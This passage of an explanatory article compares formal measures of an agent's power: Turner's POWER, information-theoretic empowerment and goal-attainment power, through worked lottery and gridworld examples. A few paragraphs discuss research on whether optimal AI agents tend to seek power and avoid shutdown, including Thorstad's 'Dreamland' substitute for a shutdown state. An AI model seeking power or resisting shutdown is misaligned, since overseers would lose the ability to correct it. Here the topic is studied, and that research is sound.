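| One bad outcome | 1 |

For agents with one good outcome, being the excluder is no better than being a booster who can raise an outcome's probability from 1/4 to 1/3, but for agents with one bad outcome, only absolute power is as good as being the excluder. No single weighting of prevention against promotion fits all these agents, so any number that puts both on one scale depends on an assumption about goals.

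An average that counts every event once gives single outcomes the same total weight as events with three outcomes, so it assumes that agents with one good outcome are exactly as common as agents with one bad outcome. This assumption can be hard to see because the average looks like a plain count of what the agent can do.

Tarsney gives two more examples of how the distribution of an agent's utilities matters. If most are close together and a few are extreme, the agent will mainly want to influence the extreme outcomes. If about half are near 1 and half near 0, it will mainly want some outcome from the better half and care little which. For instance, with two outcomes worth 1 and two worth 0, an agent gets 2/3 as either the excluder or the booster.

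He concludes that a notion of power defined without reference to where goals come from must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents will choose. A forecaster who knows the distribution of goals can calculate the probability of each choice, but these probabilities still may not produce a ranking, as with the three city lotteries.

### How many agents gain, and how much

POWER also differs from a prediction of agents' choices because it measures how much agents gain, while a prediction depends on how many gain anything. Suppose the stronger booster has 97 of the 100 tickets on its chosen outcome, 90% of agents have one bad outcome, and 10% have one good outcome.

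Agents with one bad outcome still do slightly better as the excluder (1 against 0.99), so 90% of agents choose exclusion. But an agent with one good outcome gets only 1/3 as the excluder and 0.97 as the booster. The booster therefore has more POWER (0.988 against 0.933), even though 90% of agents turn that position down to avoid a loss of 0.01 each.

Turner and colleagues make the same point with an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. Under uniform rewards, the action leading to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3. They use the example to show that optimality doesn't by definition imply seeking POWER, so their theorems about when optimal agents tend to seek it need further conditions.

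The average also depends on the scale of each goal's utilities, which an agent's choices do not reveal. If we halve all of an agent's utilities, it makes the same choices as before, but the differences it contributes to POWER are half as large. A forecaster who only wants to know what the agent will do has no obvious reason to weight goals by this scale. The weighting makes more sense for an agent that must choose a situation now and will learn its goal later. If that agent can put its possible goals on a common scale, it maximizes expected utility by choosing the situation with the most POWER. Turner studies a related case, in which an AI system learns its objective from a human only after it has started to act.

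### Which goals to average over

When Turner presented these ideas in a talk, an audience member objected that power appears only under a very specific distribution over utility functions. Sampling only agents that like being unable to do things, they argued, would yield agents that want to shut themselves off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity in their paper. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

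Turner replied that with a finite number of states, one can use the maximum-entropy distribution, which for rewards between 0 and 1 means independent uniform draws, or at least draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He did not think this required much information about which goals are reasonable. Treating all states alike deals with agents that love shutdown, but it does not settle how the excluder compares with the booster, since squared uniform utilities also treat all outcomes alike. The uniform distribution gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on choosing that distribution.

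For many other pairs of situations, the choice of distribution matters less. Turner shows that if two distributions over utilities between 0 and 1 never differ by more than d in the probability they give to any set of utility functions, no situation's POWER differs by more than d between them. If the true distribution is within 0.05 of the uniform one, a sure choice among four outcomes has POWER of at least 0.75 and the excluder has at most 0.65, so the sure choice still ranks higher. The excluder and booster are tied, so even a small change in the distribution could rank one above the other.

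Sampling is also a practical way to estimate the average, though it is hard to know which distribution to sample from. Turner's bound implies that about 18,500 randomly drawn reward functions are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states there are.

Switching from all-or-nothing rewards to graded ones can also change how patience affects choices. In another of Turner's examples, an agent can go straight to one permanent state, or pass through a temporary state to either of two others. If each reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and ties are shared equally, the direct route is best with probability 10/24 for every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the probability is (3 − γ)/6, which falls from nearly 1/2 for a very impatient agent to nearly 1/3 for a very patient one.

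A forecaster who knows more can use a distribution that treats outcomes differently. Turner works through a case in which an agent can pick any of three states. Two have uniformly distributed rewards, and the third tends to be better, with a reward that is below x with probability x², like the better of two uniform draws. All three rewards are below x with probability x × x × x² = x⁴, so the third state counts as two ordinary ones, and POWER is 4/5, the same as for a choice among four ordinary states.

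Many options can also amount to little more than one. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI system's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the system can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states, the system can stay in any of them, and rewards are independent and uniform, then Dreamland's POWER is 0.99, compared with 0.8 for a sure choice among four outcomes in the outside world.

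Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for the claim that most agents would avoid shutdown. If the calculation is right, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The original argument about shutdown also relied on counting states.

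The second answer seems more plausible and is easy to express as a distribution over goals. If every agent values all 99 states equally, Dreamland's POWER is 1/2, the same as a single shutdown state's. If half of all agents value them equally and the other half have independent utilities for each state, it is 0.745. But a distribution that groups the sheep-counting states together is no longer symmetric. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are alike, as with the red and blue cars, and that requires knowing something about the agent.

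### Options the agent cannot find

Even with the right distribution over goals, POWER may overstate what a real agent can do, because it assumes that the agent acts optimally. TurnTrout gives the example of a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. Human brains are not secure systems, he argues, and some strange series of movements would probably incapacitate everyone watching. The best strategy for almost any goal would then begin with those movements, so the person's average optimal value is still high, even though they have almost no power in the ordinary sense.

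An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that death leaves the person with no influence, that survival would let them reliably choose any of four outcomes, and that utilities are uniformly distributed. With optimal play, the person's POWER is 0.8. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right movements, the average result is about 0.5000003.

To fix this, Turner proposes measuring how well the agent's own way of choosing would serve each goal. He imagines a learning algorithm, perhaps of about human ability, that takes in a goal and a history of observations and returns a strategy. The agent's power is then the average value of the strategies it returns. Turner and colleagues formalize this with a function that assigns a strategy to each reward function and discount factor. If this function always returns an optimal strategy, the result is ordinary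 POWER.

One example is an environment with an enormous number of actions. From the starting state, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn how to reach the first, second and fifth states, but it is extremely unlikely to find the action that leads to the third or the one that leads to the fourth.

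| What the agent can do, very patient and with uniform rewards | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two special actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Acts optimally | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The right-hand state ranks above the left-hand one under optimal play, but below it under the repaired measure if the agent doesn't know the special actions. The agent can also gain power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change.

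The repair requires describing what the agent could find, which is often harder than listing what it could do. Ben Pace, an audience member, said he did not know how to define which solutions a human could find, or how to tell when an AI system could find a way to take more control. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answers yet. Daniel Filan pointed out that a trained system, such as one that plays Atari games, may have no place to insert a different goal. Turner agreed that this would matter for an actual implementation, but defended the idea as a conceptual tool for now.

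Rob Miles asked how power could change over time. If a prisoner locked in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, don't they already have the power they would have outside? For optimal agents, this is largely true. Turner proves that in the limit of perfect patience, as γ approaches 1, an agent cannot increase its POWER by moving to a state it could already reach with certainty. With γ below 1, the prisoner has more POWER outside because the options there are closer. In his reply to Miles, Turner said that an agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power on average, but that surprises can change how much it has. For example, a prisoner who thinks escape is too hard would gain a lot of power if someone let them out.

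## Empowerment: how much information actions carry into the future

Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later observes. Unlike POWER, it is defined without reference to goals. If all the agent's actions have the same effects, its later observations give no information about which action it took, so its empowerment is zero.

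Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body or task, in place of specific ones such as the sugar around a bacterium or the money in a person's bank account. More sugar or money gives the bacterium or person more options, but counting possible actions would not measure those options, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

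### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948 to study communication. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information when it occurs, so a rarer outcome carries more. The entropy of a lottery is the average of this quantity:

H = the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log2(1/p).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A raffle with four equally likely winners has 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the winner. An event whose outcome is certain has 0 bits.

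The mutual information between an action A and an outcome S is the average amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here H(S) is the entropy of the outcome for an observer who knows how often the agent takes each action but not which one it took this time. H(S | A) is the average entropy left after the observer learns the action. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the average amount the observer would learn about the action from seeing the outcome.

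Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If an agent can force any of four outcomes but always picks the first, the outcome provides no new information, and the mutual information is 0. If it picks the first half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the mutual information is 1.79 bits. If it picks all four equally often, it is 2 bits. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution over actions can produce. For a noisy telephone line, it is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit messages with as few errors as desired, given enough uses of the line.

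### Computing empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal that enters such a line and its later sensor reading as the signal that comes out. For a sequence of n actions and the reading S after the last one,

empowerment = the maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S) over all probability distributions on action sequences.

The effects of an action sequence depend on where the agent starts, so each situation has its own empowerment score. If chance plays no role, the actions fully determine the sensor reading, so H(S | A) is zero. The best distribution over action sequences then makes every reachable reading equally likely, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable readings.

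When there is chance, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe in a survey that is also titled *Empowerment*:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out the average lottery that results, and how far each action's own lottery diverges from it. The divergence is the sum of p(s | a) × log2[p(s | a)/p(s)] over all outcomes s.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
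4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate of capacity barely changes.

Suppose an agent has three buttons. The first two produce outcome 1, and the third produces outcome 2. If the agent presses each button with equal probability, outcome 1 occurs 2/3 of the time, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The divergences are log2(3/2) for the first two buttons and log2(3) for the third, so the algorithm multiplies their probabilities by 1.5, 1.5 and 3. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The two outcomes are now equally likely, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which would be the same if the agent lacked one of the first two buttons.

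### Scores for the test situations

A sure choice among k outcomes has an empowerment of log2 k bits. In the exclusion and boost cases, the four actions are symmetric, so they carry the most information when the agent uses them equally often, and the outcome then has an entropy of 2 bits. Once an observer knows which outcome the agent excluded, three equally likely ones remain, with an entropy of log2 3, or 1.585 bits. Empowerment is the difference, 0.415 bits. A boost lottery has an entropy of 1.792 bits, so empowerment in that case is 0.208 bits.

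| Situation | Empowerment in bits | POWER, uniform utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sure choice among all four outcomes | 2 | 0.800 |
| Sure choice among three outcomes | 1.585 | 0.750 |
| Sure choice between two outcomes | 1 | 0.667 |
| Exclude one outcome or boost one | 0.415 | 0.617 |
| Exclusion case | 0.415 | 0.600 |
| Boost case | 0.208 | 0.600 |
| Outcome 1 happens regardless | 0 | 0.500 |
| Equal raffle, no influence | 0 | 0.500 |

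The excluder's score is exactly twice the booster's, even though their lotteries are equally far from the equal raffle. In that raffle, each outcome contributes 0.5 bits to the entropy. Excluding an outcome removes its 0.5 bits, while the other three contributions rise only slightly, to 0.528 each. Boosting an outcome from 1/4 to 1/2 leaves its contribution at 0.5, because it occurs more often but is less informative when it does, so the entropy falls only because the other three contributions drop to 0.431 each. Expected utility, by contrast, changes in proportion to probability, so a shift of the same size has the same effect on POWER whether or not it reduces a probability to zero.

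Much of the excluder's lead depends on ruling out an outcome with complete certainty. If the excluded outcome still has a 1% chance and the others have 33% each, empowerment falls by about a sixth, from 0.415 to 0.350 bits. POWER with uniform utilities falls only from 0.600 to 0.596.

A booster would have to give its chosen outcome a probability of 0.61 to match the excluder's empowerment, compared with 0.50 to match the excluder's POWER with uniform utilities. So empowerment does determine how much promotion counts as equal to a given amount of prevention, even though its definition includes no goals. Since empowerment ranks every pair of situations, Tarsney's result about complete rankings applies to it too.

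If outcomes are fully observable, a situation that ranks at least as high as another by inclusion has at least as much empowerment, because the agent can give the extra actions probability zero. But the extra actions may not increase empowerment. For example, an agent that can either exclude an outcome or boost one has the same empowerment as one that can only exclude. The boost lotteries diverge from the equal raffle by only 0.208 bits, so adding them to the mixture would lower the mutual information. Yet under uniform utilities, half of all agents would rather boost than exclude, and a random agent offered the wider set or exclusion alone chooses the wider set with probability 3/4.

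Empowerment handles the candle and the money better than inclusion, which treated them alike. A candle adds 0.03 bits if it gives a fiftieth outcome to an agent that can already reliably choose among 49, while money adds 5.64 bits if it lets an agent with only one certain outcome reliably choose among 50.

### What the sensor picks up

These scores assume that the agent observes exactly which outcome occurs. If its sensor shows only whether the outcome is among the first two or the last two, exclusion no longer scores higher than boosting, and both score 0.08 bits.

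Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent moves around a grid containing a box. When the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is highest near the box. When the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere, even though the agent can change the world just as much. A box that cannot move lowers empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's movement, whether or not the agent can see it.

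This restriction suits a measure that an animal or robot calculates for itself. It suits an outsider less well if they want to know how much an agent can affect others, because damage the agent never notices does not count. The outsider can substitute a sensor that shows the full state of the world, but then has to decide how finely to describe that state. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, and the answer depends on whether the sensor registers the hands or only the page.

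### How far ahead to look

Suppose one room has three exits, each to a separate dead end, and another has a single exit to a hall with ten dead ends beyond it. If the agent must move at every step until it reaches a dead end, the first room scores 1.58 bits over one step and the second scores 0. Over two steps, the first still scores 1.58 bits, but the second scores 3.32. Empowerment does not count anything after step n, whereas POWER discounts distant options gradually.

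In a ten-by-ten maze where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, Salge and colleagues report five-step empowerment values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. With one step, a cell in the open has the same empowerment as the centre of a small walled room. With 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all cells have an empowerment of log2 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer ranks them.

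Long horizons are also expensive to compute. Five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten.

### Plans that respond to what happens

The 2005 definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. Suppose an agent can turn a coin over or leave it after it lands. If the agent decides before the toss, the final face is heads half the time either way, so the agent's empowerment over that face is 0. If the agent can look at the coin before deciding, it can choose the final face, and that choice carries 1 bit.

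Salge and colleagues expected that such feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) gives an example in which it changes the ranking. A narrow bridge over water connects a small area to a large open one, and the wind sometimes pushes a robot in a random direction. A robot that falls in the water can do nothing more. If the robot must commit to a fixed sequence of actions, empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, because many sequences end in the water. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the most empowerment therefore stays on the small side. If the robot can correct its course, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. The two versions agree when there is no wind, and the gap widens as the wind gets stronger.

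Feedback makes influence harder to measure, because actions then also carry information about earlier observations. Suppose an agent watches two coin tosses that it cannot affect, and after the first toss it calls out the face it has just seen. Its actions and observations share 1 bit of mutual information, although it has no influence on the coins. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the flow from actions to later observations:

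I(A → S) = the sum, over steps i, of I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations reveal. Both terms are zero for the agent that repeats the first toss. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) write in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that Philippe Capdepuy used the maximum of this quantity to define empowerment for agents that respond to feedback. They call the flow of information in the other direction, from observations to actions, plasticity, and they prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

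Tiomkin and colleagues use a different quantity, the mutual information between the final state and everything before it, including the intermediate states. It therefore also counts the effects of noise, as they acknowledge. A spectator who sees a coin land and then sees it still lying there scores 1 bit, because the first observation predicts the second. Some of the robot's higher score on the bridge may likewise reflect where the wind has blown it. They mention an alternative that excludes the effects of noise, but chose this one because a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

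### Final states and whole trajectories

Empowerment can be measured over the final state or over the whole trajectory, which includes every state along the way. A walker on a line who takes three steps, each to the left or right, can end in four places, which gives 2 bits, but can take eight routes, which gives 3 bits. An agent that makes a single choice among five permanent outcomes scores 2.32 bits on either measure, so the walker ranks below this agent by final state but above it by trajectory.

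Counting trajectories makes sense if the route matters, as it does to someone who wants to avoid a certain street. But it can inflate the score with differences that matter to nobody. Salge and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where the sensor records every past action, every action sequence leads to a different reading, so all situations with the same number of sequences get the same score.

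### Influence that serves no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person's empowerment can be high even when they cannot reach any of their goals. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can either let the person move to the goals, or block the goals and give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore provide the switches and block every goal. The switches still score higher if only final states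 are counted, with 6 bits compared with 2.32 for the open goals.

POWER would have the same problem if every switch setting had its own independent utility. A utility distribution in which nobody cares about the switches would fix it. For empowerment, the equivalent fix is a sensor that shows only the goals, which reduces the board's score to 0. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), which extends empowerment to several agents, likewise describes the sensor as selecting what the agent seeks to control. Choosing a sensor this way reintroduces goals into the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead replaces empowerment with a measure of goal attainment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high attainment guarantees a minimum of empowerment, but not the reverse.

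The behaviour that achieves the maximum also serves no goal. If an agent can reliably bring about any of four outcomes, its actions carry 2 bits only when it picks each outcome a quarter of the time. An agent that wants one of them picks it every time, so its actions carry no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximizing directed information the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

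This does not undermine empowerment as a measure of what an agent could do. Even an agent built to seek empowerment only imagines the random action sequences rather than acting them out, as Tiomkin and colleagues explain. It uses them to score each nearby state, then moves to the state with the highest score. But the agent's actual behaviour does matter when researchers estimate empowerment from it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) does this by averaging over the actions that language-model agents tend to take. An agent that could force any of four outcomes but always chose the same one would score 0 on such an estimate, the same as an agent with no choice.

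## Counting attainable goals and preferring reliable ones

Empowerment can be high even when a person can reach none of their goals. Goal-attainment power avoids this by counting the goals a person can reach, giving less weight to those they can reach only some of the time. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed the measure as part of an objective for AI systems, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives it from axioms. When a person can reach each goal either with certainty or not at all, the measure ranks situations by the number of reachable goals, much as Pattanaik and Xu rank menus by the number of options. Unlike their rule, it also covers situations that involve chance.

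### From goals to a score

A goal is the set of states in which the person has what they want. In the examples below, goals concern only final outcomes, so each goal is an event.

The person's capability for a goal, C, measures how well they could attain it from their current state if they pursued it:

- C is 1 if the current state belongs to the goal.
- C is 0 if the process has ended in a state outside the goal.
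- Otherwise, C is γ times the average value of C in the next state.

As in POWER, γ is the discount factor, so C is the probability of reaching the goal, multiplied by γ for each step it takes. If γ is 0.9 and the person has a 0.8 chance of reaching the goal in exactly two steps, C is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.648. *A Fair Objective* gives six axioms for capability, but they do not fully determine this formula. The paper uses the simplest formula that fits them and describes this choice as pragmatic.

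The score combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

goal-attainment power = log2 of the sum, over all goals, of C^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much unreliable goals count. If each city is a goal, the traveller who can either book Bangkok or enter the prize draw has, without discounting, a capability of 1 for Bangkok and 1/2 for each of Amsterdam and Cardiff. If ζ is 1, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If ζ is 2, the two unreliable goals contribute 1/4 each, and she has 0.58 bits.

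The capabilities come from a model of how the person behaves, so the score also reflects their mistakes. Suppose a menu has k buttons, each leading to a different goal, and the person is nine times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other one. They reach their goal with probability 9/(k + 8). With ζ = 2, the score is 0.70 bits for two buttons, 1.34 for eight and −0.53 for a hundred, and each button added beyond eight lowers it. Adding buttons cannot lower the score of someone who always acts optimally, since they can ignore the extra options.

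A score is negative when the terms C^ζ add up to less than 1. *A Fair Objective* normally rules this out by requiring that at least one goal already holds in the current state. Including exactly one such goal adds 1 to every sum without changing the order of situations, so the scores below omit it.

### What the axioms require

*A Fair Objective* derives the score from seven axioms:

- *Neutrality*: the score depends on how high the capabilities are, but not on which goals they belong to.
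- *Monotonicity*: the score rises, without jumps, when any capability rises.
- *Independence*: a goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person cannot reach does not change the score.
- *Reliability preference*: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
- *Delay invariance*: multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, does not change the order of situations.
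- *Additivity*: if a person takes part in two processes that do not affect each other, and each goal combines one goal from each process, the scores add up.

Neutrality, monotonicity and independence imply that the score applies one increasing function to each capability, adds up the results and applies another increasing function to the total. Delay invariance and the axiom about unreachable goals make the first function a power, C^ζ, with ζ above zero. Additivity then requires the second function to be a logarithm. When two processes are independent, the capability for a combined goal is the product of the two separate capabilities, so the total for the combined process is the product of the two totals, which a logarithm turns into a sum.

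These six axioms would allow ζ to be 1, or even 1/2. Only reliability preference requires it to be above 1. Suppose a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. The total stays at 1 if ζ is 1, but if ζ is 2, the sum of the squares rises from 0.52 to 0.58, because squaring gives more weight to a gain in the larger number than to an equal loss in the smaller one.

The axioms allow any ζ above 1, and *A Fair Objective* argues for 2 by symmetry. A person who can guarantee any one of k outcomes scores log2 k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) × log2 k. The paper interprets this second situation as the opposite extreme, in which nature has all the power, and suggests that the two scores should be equally far from zero, which requires ζ to be 2.

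### Two certain outcomes or two coin tosses

The paper illustrates the preference for reliability with two situations. In the first, a person can choose between two certain outcomes. In the second, they can choose between two coin tosses, one that decides between outcomes 1 and 2 and another that decides between outcomes 3 and 4.

If each single outcome is a goal, the first person has two capabilities of 1, for a score of 1 bit. The second has four capabilities of 1/2, for a score of 2 − ζ bits, which is 1 if ζ is 1 and 0 if ζ is 2. Empowerment is 1 bit in both situations. The second person's choice between coin tosses can produce an outcome with 2 bits of entropy, but 1 of those bits comes from the coin.

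*A Fair Objective* proves a more general relation for a single choice by someone who acts optimally, with single outcomes as goals. If ζ is 1, the score is at least as high as empowerment. For larger ζ, it is at least as high as the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of

I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A).

The subtracted term penalizes uncertainty that remains once the action is known. When ζ = 2, this penalty cancels the one bit that the choice between coin tosses would otherwise have.

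### Is the preference for reliability justified?

Heitzig and Potham originally chose a ζ above 1 to give an AI system an incentive to reduce uncertainty for people. That is a reason to include the preference in an AI system's objective, but it doesn't show that the person with two certain outcomes has more power. If the person's goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, they attain it half the time in either situation.

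Research on freedom of choice offers an alternative. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues that a person's freedom depends on both how many options they have and how capable they are of realizing them. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on an earlier version of this work, recounts Côté's example of Regina and Willy. Each can spend an evening on job applications, logic problems, essays or drinks with friends. Regina reliably does what she decides to do, but Willy usually gives in to temptation. Côté measures each person's freedom by adding up the chances of success they would have with each option.

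This total corresponds to setting ζ to 1. If Willy had a 1/2 chance of carrying out each of four plans, his total would be 2, the same as for someone who could reliably carry out two. The commentary states this idea as an axiom called distribution independence, which implies that evening out a person's chances across their options makes no difference. Reliability preference contradicts this axiom. Under both views, an unreliable option counts for less than a reliable one, so the observation that Willy is less free than Regina doesn't support a ζ above 1.

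Reliability preference also reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, which holds that a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off is an improvement as long as they don't swap positions. *A Fair Objective* follows this principle when it combines the power of different people, but does the opposite across one person's goals. With ζ at 2, a person with an even chance of attaining either of two goals scores −1 bit. If the chances become 0.9 and 0.1, the score rises to −0.29, even if the person wants the second goal and their chance of attaining it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

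The intuition about the coin tosses may also come from goals that the example omits. Someone who would be happy with either outcome 1 or outcome 3 succeeds for certain if they can choose between outcomes 1 and 2, but only half the time if they must choose a coin toss. If every non-empty event is a goal, the capabilities add up to 12 for the two certain outcomes and 11 for the coin tosses, so the certain outcomes rank higher even if ζ is 1.

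Côté also proposes measuring how robustly options are available, meaning how much about the world would have to change for the person to lose them. Probabilities don't capture this kind of reliability. Someone who can do as they please only because a more powerful person happens to permit it might have a capability of 1 for every goal, and no value of ζ would then distinguish them from someone who needs no permission.

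### Scores for the test situations

The table gives scores in bits for a setting with four outcomes, one step and no discounting. The goals are the four single outcomes in the first two columns and all 15 non-empty events in the last two.

| Situation | Single outcomes, ζ = 1 | Single outcomes, ζ = 2 | All events, ζ = 1 | All events, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choice among all four outcomes | 2 | 2 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
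| Sure choice between two outcomes | 1 | 1 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Choice between two coin tosses | 1 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.17 |
| Exclusion case | 0.42 | −1.17 | 3.37 | 3.02 |
| Boost case | 1 | 0 | 3.37 | 2.90 |
| Outcome 1 happens regardless | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal raffle, no influence | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2.32 |

When ζ is 2, the booster ranks above the excluder if the goals are single outcomes, but below it if the goals are all non-empty events. When ζ is 1, the booster's advantage on single outcomes cancels the excluder's advantage on three-outcome events, as in the event average. Squaring the capabilities makes the excluder's advantage larger, at 11/36 for each three-outcome event, compared with the booster's 5/36 for each single outcome.

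If only events with exactly two outcomes count as goals, the situations tie for every ζ, because both agents can give any such event a probability of 2/3. The choice of goals therefore affects the ranking, as the choice of population did for POWER. When ζ is 1, averaging capabilities over single outcomes gives POWER for agents with one good outcome, and averaging them over all events gives Tarsney's event average, apart from the empty event.

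Raising ζ above 1 brings back the problem of crediting agents with events that would have happened anyway. Neither the spectator of a raffle nor a person bound to get outcome 1 can change anything, and with ζ at 1 they have the same score. With ζ at 2, the spectator ranks lower. If goals are single outcomes, the person bound to get outcome 1 also ties with the booster and ranks above the excluder. If all non-empty events are goals, that person ranks above the booster.

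For very large ζ, every capability below 1 contributes almost nothing, and the sum approaches the number of events the agent can force. With all non-empty events as goals, the person stuck with outcome 1 scores higher than the booster once ζ exceeds about 1.77. A preference for reliability therefore raises people's scores for living in a predictable world, whether or not they have any influence over it. That may be acceptable in an objective meant to make people's lives more predictable, but it is a defect in a measure of what they can bring about.

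### Choosing the goals

Heitzig and Potham advise against treating each individual state as a goal. They consider such goals too specific for complex environments, and the resulting scores are poorly behaved when someone refines the model.

Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes, which gives a score of 1 bit. Someone then counts outcome 1 as two separate outcomes, depending on how a distant coin lands. The person has a capability of 1 for outcome 2 and 1/2 for each version of outcome 1. With ζ = 2, the score falls to 0.58 bits, although the person's situation hasn't changed. With ζ = 1, it stays at 1 bit. If the person instead controls the detail that divides outcome 1, the score rises to 1.58 bits for any ζ, even if nobody cares about that detail.

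They suggest dividing the possible courses of events into groups so that each course attains exactly one goal. But someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can change the ranking. In the test situations, the excluder and booster tie if outcomes 1 and 2 form one group and outcomes 3 and 4 form another, but the booster ranks higher if all four outcomes are kept separate.

*A Fair Objective* notes that the list of goals can distort the score, for instance if it includes many variations of one goal but only one of another. It therefore considers making every state in the model a goal. Nobody would have to write a separate list, but whoever builds the model would determine the goals by deciding which states to distinguish.

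The paper also suggests weighting goals by how likely the person is to hold them, with an AI system updating the weights as it learns about the person. This would reduce the influence of goals that nobody has. However, the measure would then require beliefs about what people want, and avoiding such beliefs is part of its appeal.

### How much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal

A quantity that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation connects empowerment and goal-attainment power. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory that results when they pursue it, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching the trajectory.

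They prove that three inequalities hold:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The floor is a minimum amount of revelation that follows from the person's power score. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no trajectory attains more than one of them, and none holds at the start. An observer guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. If the person's score is P bits, this guess is right with probability at least 2^P/N, so the chance of error is at most e = 1 − 2^P/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives the floor:

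log2 N − h(e) − e × log2(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If 2^P/N is no better than the 1/N chance of a blind guess, the floor is zero.

The other two inequalities concern the person's actions. A goal can affect the trajectory only through what the person does, so revelation cannot exceed the directed information from their actions to later states. Empowerment here is the maximum of that directed information over all ways of acting, so it is at least as large as the directed information the person generates by pursuing goals.

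The excluder and booster show how much these quantities can differ. In the table, each goal is a single outcome and ζ is 1, which the theorem allows.

| Situation | Floor from attainment | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion case | 0.025 bits | up to 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits |
| Boost case | 0.208 bits | 0.208 bits | 0.208 bits |

For the booster, all the quantities are equal. The excluder's actions can carry twice as much information, but hardly any of it comes from success in attaining a single outcome. An excluder who wants outcome 1 can rule out any one of the other three, but still gets outcome 1 only a third of the time.

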